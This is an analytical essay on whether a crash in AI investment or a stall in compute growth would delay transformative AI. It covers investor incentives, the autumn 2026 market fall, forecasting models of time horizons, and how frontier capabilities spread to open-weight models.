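The 2% and the ten years are invented to illustrate the incentive. Signs of progress raise p and shorten the expected wait, so they can bring investors back quickly. But a crash makes investors more cautious. If they demanded a 20% annual return, they would want about even odds of success for a project with a five-year wait, and would refuse one with a ten-year wait even if success were certain. Private investors could therefore stay away for years even if the prize had not shrunk.

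AI companies also earn money from existing products. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's Sevilla and Edelman put the companies' revenue at tens of billions of dollars a year and said it was roughly tripling annually. Investors who care only about those sales have a reason to return whether or not AI ever does most paid work. A government that fears a rival's AI-equipped military may pay for the technology without expecting a profit.

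### What a crash removes and what it leaves

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks a crash in AI shares would delay transformative AI only modestly. A 50% fall might add a couple of years to his estimate of when it will arrive, partly because start-ups without revenue would fail to raise money. He points out that such falls are common, and that Nvidia's shares lost 60% in 2022. Those shares recovered in the boom that followed ChatGPT, though investors in 2022 were worried more about interest rates and weak demand from gamers than about AI.

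One of Todd's readers replied that AI is unusually sensitive to investment because growth in compute and algorithms depends on growing budgets and numbers of researchers. A crash would therefore slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. By contrast, the reader argued, a shortage of money would hardly have slowed the iPhone's development, since Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

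Todd agreed that AI would slow a lot if investment in compute fell sharply and stayed down. But he answered that share prices can crash without investment falling much, because the largest technology companies have steady income from other businesses. He conceded that this had seemed more plausible when he first wrote, before companies borrowed so much to build data centres. He also argued that much of the coming growth in compute will come from investments already made. If companies cut spending today, the effect might take a couple of years to appear, and new advances might have revived investment by then. This persuaded the reader that a crash was less likely to set off a spiral of falling investment and slowing progress.

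AI chips would probably stay in use after a crash, even if many of their owners went bankrupt. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* describes the British railway mania of the 1840s, which ruined its investors but left a network that stayed almost entirely in use, because the lines earned enough to cover their running costs. AI chips would probably do the same, because electricity is only a small part of their lifetime cost. Anyone who bought them cheaply from a bankrupt company would have good reason to keep them running.

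However, chips do not last as long as railways. Transformer estimates that AI data centres have a useful life of perhaps three to five years. If the computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the computing power in use is less than a year old. Most of it would therefore still be useful after a two-year funding shortage, but little of it would be after ten years.

Trained models and published methods would survive a crash. Start-ups, hiring and new construction would suffer first. Big companies would probably lead any recovery. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues that a glut of cheap three-year-old chips would not let newcomers challenge technology giants that can afford the latest ones.

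### The market fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. Two days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion. On 5 November, after the Democratic Party won the midterm elections, the index fell 5.5% to 24,315, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026).

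Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors feared the Democrats would slow the construction of data centres, higher interest rates would stop smaller firms from borrowing, and AI would not earn back what companies were spending on it. Only the last fear concerns the incentive to invest in AI.

On 20 November the index dropped another 5.3%, to 22,618. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), Nvidia fell 14% that day after reports that the US securities regulator was examining its accounts, bringing its loss since 6 October to more than 40%. By the close on 4 December the index had partly recovered to 24,187, up 7% from 20 November, despite a 2.4% fall that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) links that fall to reports that OpenAI's revenue had not grown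 for two months and was nearly 20% below target.

The largest companies kept spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, collected their plans for the year.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
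| SpaceX, which owns xAI | up to $88 billion |

For the first four, that is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). None of the four cut its plans in late October, and Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*). Alphabet and Amazon kept to their plans despite slower growth in their advertising businesses.

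This is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it looks, because the companies gave those figures before the two big falls in November, when only two months of the year were left. Their plans for 2027 will be a better test. Some banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion next year, but that forecast dates from April.

The companies also have less financial leeway than they did when Todd first wrote. In the third quarter, all five except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. If lenders became unwilling to cover the difference, those four would have to cut spending or find the money elsewhere.

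Smaller firms are already under pressure. By 5 November, CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing power, had lost half or more of their market value, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record. Reuters also reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-centre projects run by outside firms, and that the bank UBS thought pauses in construction could threaten around 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028. Losing that capacity would slow the growth of compute that year but leave existing compute untouched, much as Todd predicted.

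Investors are still putting money into AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares fell 8.5% the next day but by 4 December were 45% above their initial price.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. It still has $130 billion, enough to last nearly three years at this year's expected burn of $45 billion. Forlini attributes OpenAI's trouble partly to a poorly received model and strong competition, which suggests that some customers are moving to other AI companies rather than giving up on AI.

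I think the autumn's events modestly support premise 4. Money was available to a leading developer during a severe sell-off, but the sell-off has lasted only two months, and nobody yet knows how much spending will fall along with share prices.

### Why growth may slow without a crash

Epoch AI argues that investment in compute will slow even if investors stay confident. Its economic model, GATE, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch considers dubious. Nobody would risk that much while the returns are so uncertain. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to pay for the next one.

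Each of these steps takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that take longer to build.

| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
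| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the product. In 2025 OpenAI had compute worth about $15 billion, and the total was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch expects the accumulating delays to push the date back to about 2035. That would mean average growth of about 1.5× a year.

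Some projects go much faster than the table suggests. xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and better tests of what AI can do might show investors the likely returns before a product goes on sale. Epoch allows that a tenfold increase might add only four months. Its count of chip sales through mid-2026 does not clearly show the predicted slowdown, but most companies have yet to reach the largest scales in the table.

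After a crash, developers could quickly return to their former scale by putting idle chips back to work. To grow beyond that, they would need factories that chipmakers might have cancelled in the meantime, and a new one takes four to five years to build. Investment could therefore return well before compute started growing again.

### Whether China would take the lead

Premise 4 doesn't require American investors to return if somebody else will pay. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), published by the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that China would be well placed to pay. Its AI developers draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and the work is spread across universities, small firms and hedge funds. American companies short of money would lay off staff, raise prices and look for military contracts. Chinese developers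 could then win customers in poorer countries with cheaper models that anyone can download.

This analysis gives a performance plateau in language models as one likely cause of a crash, which is less plausible now because models have improved enormously since it came out last December. The argument about funding does not depend on that claim, and a state that sees AI as a matter of national power has reason to keep funding it even if share prices fall.

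But Chatham House describes mostly a lead in selling and using AI, which a country can gain without building the most capable systems. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin that China is less exposed to a crash because it concentrates on using AI in factories, logistics and public services, "rather than frontier models for their own sake". The same priorities would give it less reason to push towards dangerous AI while American companies were retreating. That could change if Chinese leaders saw a chance to overtake the United States. Even then, they would need more than money, because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

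The United States might also step in. In 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts for military AI to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Replacing private investment would cost far more. Even a quarter of the $828 billion that the five big spenders plan to invest this year is about $207 billion, a fifth of US defence spending. A government could more easily keep one or two developers going through a crash than maintain the whole industry's growth.

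### What would show that the incentive had gone

Premise 4 allows money to leave as long as it eventually comes back, so a crash lasting a year or two would not refute it. Years of wide use with weak returns would be much stronger evidence against it. Late in 2025 it looked as if this might be happening. The Bulletin cited MIT research in which 95% of companies got no return from their trials of generative AI, and census figures suggesting that use by large American companies had stopped growing.

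Business demand has since been strong. OpenAI says its annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly revenue at Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, which also sells non-AI computing, grew 48% in a year to $33.2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

Revenue still has to catch up with spending. Transformer cites an estimate by the investor Harris Kupperman that the industry would need at least $320 billion a year in revenue for a decade to break even on its 2025 investment, and it has invested far more since. If revenue levelled off below the cost of replacing worn-out chips and stayed there for five years or so, owners would let their stock of chips shrink. Investors would then have good evidence that the returns from AI were smaller or further away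 than they had thought.

A lasting loss of researchers to other fields would also count against the premise, because money alone cannot quickly replace people who know how to train frontier models. Layoffs alone would not show such a loss. After the dot-com crash, for example, new companies could hire skilled developers for less than during the boom. Several years in which experienced researchers left and few students replaced them would be stronger evidence against the premise. AI systems that do research could make up for some of the loss, as long as somebody paid to run them.

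Funding and researchers returned to AI after the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s. Keeping them away for good would probably take something worse than a market crash, such as a decades-long depression.

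## How long the delay would be

The further away a system is when a stall begins, the longer the stall delays it. If progress slows to a quarter of its former speed, a system that was one year away arrives three years late, and one that was five years away arrives fifteen years late. Forecasters' estimates imply delays of about one to sixteen years, partly because their milestones are at different distances when compute stops growing. These milestones, such as the ability to do software tasks that take a person a month, are substitutes for dangerous AI itself.

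### Why time horizons might slow in step with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, and the compute that developers used for research and training also grew at a roughly constant rate. The paper assumes that time horizon depends only on effective compute:

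time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. A second equation, which economists use for research in general, describes how fast A improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate of improvement and E is experimental compute. λ measures how much extra research comes from extra compute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The link between compute and time horizon follows in four steps.

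1. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As methods improve, A^β rises and growth slows, unless more experimental compute makes up for it.
2. Growth stays steady only if E^λ and A^β rise at the same rate. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of E.
3. The growth rate of time horizon is γ × (growth of C + growth of A), where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute.
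4. If C and E both grow at a rate g, time horizon grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

If γ, λ and β are constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so halving a fivefold yearly increase gives a 2.2-fold increase (the square root of five).

The paper puts γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. For λ/β it uses an earlier estimate for OpenAI of about 0.95. Effective compute now grows 15× a year, and at that rate time horizon should double every 6.8 months, close to the historical rate. In a stall with flat spending, compute would grow 1.4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 1.4^0.95 = 1.38×, so time horizon would double only every 28 months.

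The result depends on γ staying the same as models grow. The team checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, which holds A fixed. If γ is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should give straight lines with the same slope. The team inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured Llama's on METR's own tasks less carefully than METR usually does.

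A single slope, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, explained 90.6% of the variation in the 30 data points (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the biggest model had too little data for its size and some of its compute was wasted. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

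A curve that flattens at higher compute fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. If the flattening is real, delays would be longer, at seven years instead of two for tasks that take a person a week. Two families of models are too few to establish whether it is real, and Whitfill and colleagues do not treat the check as decisive.

One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the final year's rate. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. As a result, AI can complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years, because that milestone was further away and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. The forecast assumes only a slowdown in compute growth, so a complete halt would cause longer delays.

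The second equation has no term for researchers, human or AI. Experimental compute is the only bottleneck, so in this model AI systems cannot speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. An appendix adds human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6× a year. With staff included, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, if compute stopped growing while hiring continued, time horizons would grow at about a tenth of their former rate. AI researchers could multiply much faster than human staff, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until AI-driven research takes off by itself.

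### What METR has measured since

Time horizons have grown faster than the trend behind the forecast. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports time horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* says time horizons now double every four months.

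A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. At four months per doubling, AI reaches one-month tasks 15 months after Opus 4.6, in the spring of 2027. Starting from 5.3 hours instead moves the date to the autumn. Both dates come before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections, so that slowdown would not delay the milestone.

The faster growth is also hard to explain under the theory, because the growth of time horizons sped up by a factor of 1.75 and the growth of training compute did not rise to match. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the change to reinforcement learning, and expects growth to fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute. According to 80,000 Hours, it was a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and is now the majority, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total. If this explanation is right, the doubling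 time of time horizons should soon lengthen again.

METR's older tasks are too short to show whether that has happened. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For their November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Such judgment matters for AI research, so time horizons on tasks a computer can check may overstate how close AI is to doing research alone.

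The estimated doubling time is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The time horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. That would shift the date of a milestone by about five months at the present pace, but by almost three years if time horizons doubled every 28 months.

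Some doublings of AI's time horizon can be harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Because part of the past growth was over this easier range, steady growth is weaker evidence for a constant γ.

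### Repeating six years of scaling

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) calculated how long the compute in the systems that developers use for their largest training runs would take to repeat its growth from 2022 to 2028.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10^18 | not given |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
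| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projection | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |

The increase is about 3.55× a year, or 2,000× in six years. At the same pace a system in 2030 would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending levels off, only price-performance is left, at about 1.4× a year. Another 2,000× then takes

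log 2,000 / log 1.4 ≈ 22 years

and compute reaches that level around 2050.

In the comments on his post, Nesov moved the date to about 2045. He noted that the biggest technology companies of 2025 could each invest three to four times as much in a year as the largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost. Similar growth after an AI slowdown might pay for an $840 billion system by 2050, six times his original figure of $140 billion, which would bring the date forward by about five years. The original figure may also be too low, since Amazon alone plans $220 billion of capital spending this year. At 1.4× growth, each doubling of the budget brings the date forward by two years.

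If chip progress slowed along with spending, as a different commenter expected, even 2050 would be too early.

Nesov's 22-year figure is based on compute alone. In the earlier example of flat spending, which also includes better algorithms, a 1,000× gap in effective compute closed about eight years late, and a 2,000× gap would close about nine years late.

A shortage of text could lengthen the delay. Nesov estimated that a mixture-of-experts model trained on the 2028 system could use 1,400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of the web, held about 240 trillion before filtering. A second 2,000-fold increase in compute would therefore improve training on text less than the first did.

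His remarks on reinforcement learning are now out of date. In spring 2025 he saw no public evidence that it worked beyond a modest amount of training, or that the gains extended far beyond competition mathematics and programming. He cited experiments in which the original model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts at each problem, which suggested that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Developers have since scaled the method up greatly, and 80,000 Hours reports that AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026. The method's success makes it less likely that AI progress will stall when spending levels off, but does not change how fast compute grows afterwards.

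### Freezing compute in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes the AI labour that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. It estimates how much effective compute a milestone needs, then simulates how chips, human researchers and AI systems produce progress towards it (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Some of the model's numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

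In 2026 a member of the team ran the model with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, and assumed that training and experimental compute stopped growing on a chosen date.

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

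The team member then reconstructed the first delay by hand. Growth in training compute directly supplies about half the progress towards the Automated Coder, and a freeze removes that half. The other half comes from better software. Ten times as much experimental compute yields about 2.5 times as much research effort, and 100 times as many coders yield perhaps 3 times as much. At the model's projected growth rates, growth in experimental compute supplies about 70% of the yearly increase in research effort. Without that growth, software progress gradually falls towards 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half the normal rate over the first 12 years. Total progress therefore averages about a quarter of its normal rate, and a wait of about three years becomes one of about twelve.

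Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had independently guessed that progress would fall to a quarter of its speed. He reasoned in much the same way, so the agreement adds little evidence.

The later freeze adds far less delay because it stops new compute from arriving but leaves developers with what they already have. By 2029 they would have had two more years of growth and have only 1.2 years of progress left to make. Research would also continue at nearly full speed for most of that time. The wait grows from 1.2 years to 2.2, whereas immediately cutting research to a quarter of its speed would have stretched it to almost five.

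Three months after the model came out, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which would make even the best human AI researchers unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In the model, that milestone comes after the Automated Coder. If the new forecast is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would resemble the 2029 run and delay the Automated Coder by perhaps one year instead of nine. The freeze could still add almost three years to the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence.

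The new forecast rests mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress is roughly twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They could not determine why the model was wrong.

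Outsiders can't easily check the finding either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The finding makes the 2030 baseline look late, but a 2027 forecast still depends on a very recent acceleration continuing.

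### How quickly research would slow

A commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies could still work through untried ideas and learn to use their existing chips and employees better. The commenter expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

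The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use gives a similar answer. When E stops growing, A^β keeps rising, so each further improvement takes more work:

growth rate after t years = initial growth rate / (1 + t/h)

where h = 1 / (λ × growth rate of E before the freeze)

The growth rate halves after h years. The AI Futures team estimates that ten times the compute yields 2.5 times the research effort, which implies a λ of about 0.4. If experimental compute was growing 3× a year, its logarithmic growth rate was 1.1, and h = 1 / (0.4 × 1.1) = 2.3 years. The table applies this value of h to algorithmic efficiency that was also growing 3× a year.

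| Years after the freeze | Yearly growth in efficiency | Total gain since the freeze | Total gain without a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 1× | 1× |
| 2.3 | 1.7× | 5.7× | 12× |
| 4.6 | 1.4× | 16× | 150× |
| 6.9 | 1.3× | 33× | 1,900× |

Efficiency keeps rising, but a 1,000-fold gain takes about 33 years. Cheaper chips would shorten that time if developers kept buying them, because experimental compute would then grow again.

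The calculation includes only compute. Using the team's figures to add human researchers lowers h to 1.7 years if hiring stops too. If staff numbers keep doubling every year, h, the time progress takes to halve, is 2.9 years. The value of λ matters more, and h would be only 11 months if research output rose in full proportion to compute. Epoch AI gives one reason to suspect that λ is higher than assumed: the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

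Whitfill and colleagues ignore this lag because their equation adjusts within months when compute is growing quickly. This simplification works better for a mild slowdown than for a freeze. If the adjustment takes years, their forecast starts the slow period too early and somewhat overstates the delay.

### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | What happens to compute | Role of AI researchers | Delay |
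|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth slows after about 2028 | None | 4 years for one-month tasks at 50% reliability, 7 years at 80% |
| Nesov | Spending levels off after 2028 | Not considered | 11–16 years for compute to grow another 2,000× |
| AI Futures Model, 2027 freeze | Stops growing, 3 years before the milestone | They help, but lack of compute limits them | 9 years |
| AI Futures Model, 2029 freeze | Stops growing, 1.2 years before the milestone | They help, but lack of compute limits them | 1 year |

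The estimates conflict less than their range suggests. Nesov counts years of compute growth and leaves out improvements in AI methods. The two runs of the AI Futures Model use the same assumptions about research and differ only in when the freeze begins. For a stall starting now, the most plausible delay is one to three years if current methods were about to produce dangerous AI, and around a decade if dangerous AI needs about a thousand times more effective compute. The delay could be much longer if dangerous AI depends on a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

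The main disagreement is over whether AI researchers can make up for missing compute. According to Mowshowitz, METR dates the start of Anthropic's speed-up to October 2025. If the company's experimental compute has also grown about twice as fast since then, Whitfill and colleagues' equation can explain the speed-up. If compute growth was steady, AI labour must have contributed something the equation leaves out. A more direct test would be to give several research teams the same AI systems but different amounts of compute, and compare how quickly they improve a model.

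The length of the delay depends just as much on how fast ideas get harder to find. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) varied each of its assumptions in turn. Two of them changed the predicted date far more than the rest: how steeply the returns to software research diminish, and how much more of the research AI can automate as effective compute grows. Developers could estimate the first by tracking how much experimental compute each successive improvement requires.

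Nesov's projection is easier to check. If one company builds a training system costing well over $140 billion before 2030, he set the spending limit too low.

A real stall would provide the best evidence, but it would take years. All these accounts are consistent with rapid progress for the first year or two, because developers would still be using ideas and chips from the boom. If time horizons were still doubling every four months after five years of a freeze, that would refute Whitfill and colleagues. If the doubling time had instead stretched to several years by then, that would be strong evidence against the claim that AI researchers can do without more chips.

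## How frontier capability would spread during a long stall

The delays in the last comparison apply to whoever builds dangerous AI first. A long stall would also change how many others could build it, and how soon afterwards. *Diffusion* is the spread of an AI capability from the few developers who first reach it to many others. It happens during a boom too, but by the time others match the leaders' old models, the leaders are usually well ahead again. In a stall, the leaders would advance more slowly or not at all, while the cost of matching them kept falling.

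### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions, from money to computing operations and from operations to performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is price-performance and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the *access effect*). A given sum also buys higher performance (the *performance effect*).

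The access effect, in which a given capability gets cheaper to reach, can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8-fold a year. The leaders stay ahead anyway because of the performance effect, in which the same budget buys better capabilities over time. A company with a huge budget reaches a new capability first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and then an individual, and by then the first company's budget buys something much better.

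Leading AI developers have also kept raising their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, but GPT-4 then reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million. A scaling stall would end this growth in spending, which Pilz and colleagues treat separately from their two effects.

If training compute grows 5× a year and hardware improves 1.49× a year, Epoch AI's figure for chips, then spending on the largest run grows 5 / 1.49 = 3.4× a year. At that rate, a developer with $1 billion, enough for a frontier run today, could afford only about 1/425 of one in five years. If spending on the largest runs instead stopped growing at $1 billion, the same developer could still afford a frontier run in five years, and so could any company or government that had raised $1 billion by then.

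The performance effect would continue in a stall as long as algorithms and chips improved, because the leaders could build better models each year on the same budget. It would fade if performance approached a ceiling. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget has given almost no advantage since then. If capabilities themselves stalled, as in the OECD's "Progress stalls" scenario, the leaders' advantage would shrink on many tasks at once as everyone else caught up.

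### How fast a given capability gets cheaper to use

Most people who want a capability pay to use someone else's model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given test score falls. They collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. For the models that offered the best value at release, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on a test of graduate-level science and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics.

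*Open-weight* models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download, change and run them, help separate the causes of falling prices. Any company can offer such a model to customers, so sellers can charge little more than their costs. The price of using these models fell 4.6× and 4.7× a year on the two tests. Dividing by a 1.43× yearly gain from cheaper hardware leaves the contribution of better algorithms. Prices fell faster across all models, and the difference gives a rough measure of growing competition.

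| Source of the yearly price fall | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| More competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The totals are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 2.4× to 11.5× for science and 5.3× to 25.9× for mathematics. On a software engineering test, the estimate was 4.7×, but the interval included no fall. Prices fell more slowly, at 3.8× and 7.0× a year, when Gundlach and colleagues included models that were poor value.

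A stall would weaken at least two of these sources. Competition can cut prices only until sellers barely cover their costs. If improvement in the algorithms for running models slowed to 1.37× a year, as it does for training algorithms in the earlier stall example, and hardware improved 1.4× a year, the price of a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.9 a year.

The cost of running the *best* available model has meanwhile risen 3× to 18× a year, because new models are larger and reason at greater length. Leading developers with a fixed stock of chips could not keep using more computing power per answer for long, since that would leave less for other customers. They would then lose one of their main ways of staying ahead.

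### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight releases spread capabilities much faster than retraining could, because people can download a model without paying to train it. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which makes GLM.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or six by a stricter standard.

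The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking ability, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hacking and general ability. The table adds two results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research.

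| Measured by | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
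| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4–6 months |

The true gap is probably somewhat larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it had kept private. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so these comparisons miss them.

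An average can also hide the ability that matters most. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, so the ability to carry out such an attack had spread beyond the closed models. But on 41 tasks attacking a web browser's code, it never became able to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best American models did on 20.

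Running an open-weight model can take a lot of hardware. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of 40 top gaming chips. People with one such chip have to wait for a smaller model with the same abilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI put that wait at 6 to 12 months for a chip costing under $2,500, and warned that it might be longer in real use because small models are often tuned to particular tests. Memory per dollar grows only about 9% a year, so the wait depends mostly on how fast methods for making small models improve, and a stall would slow that improvement.

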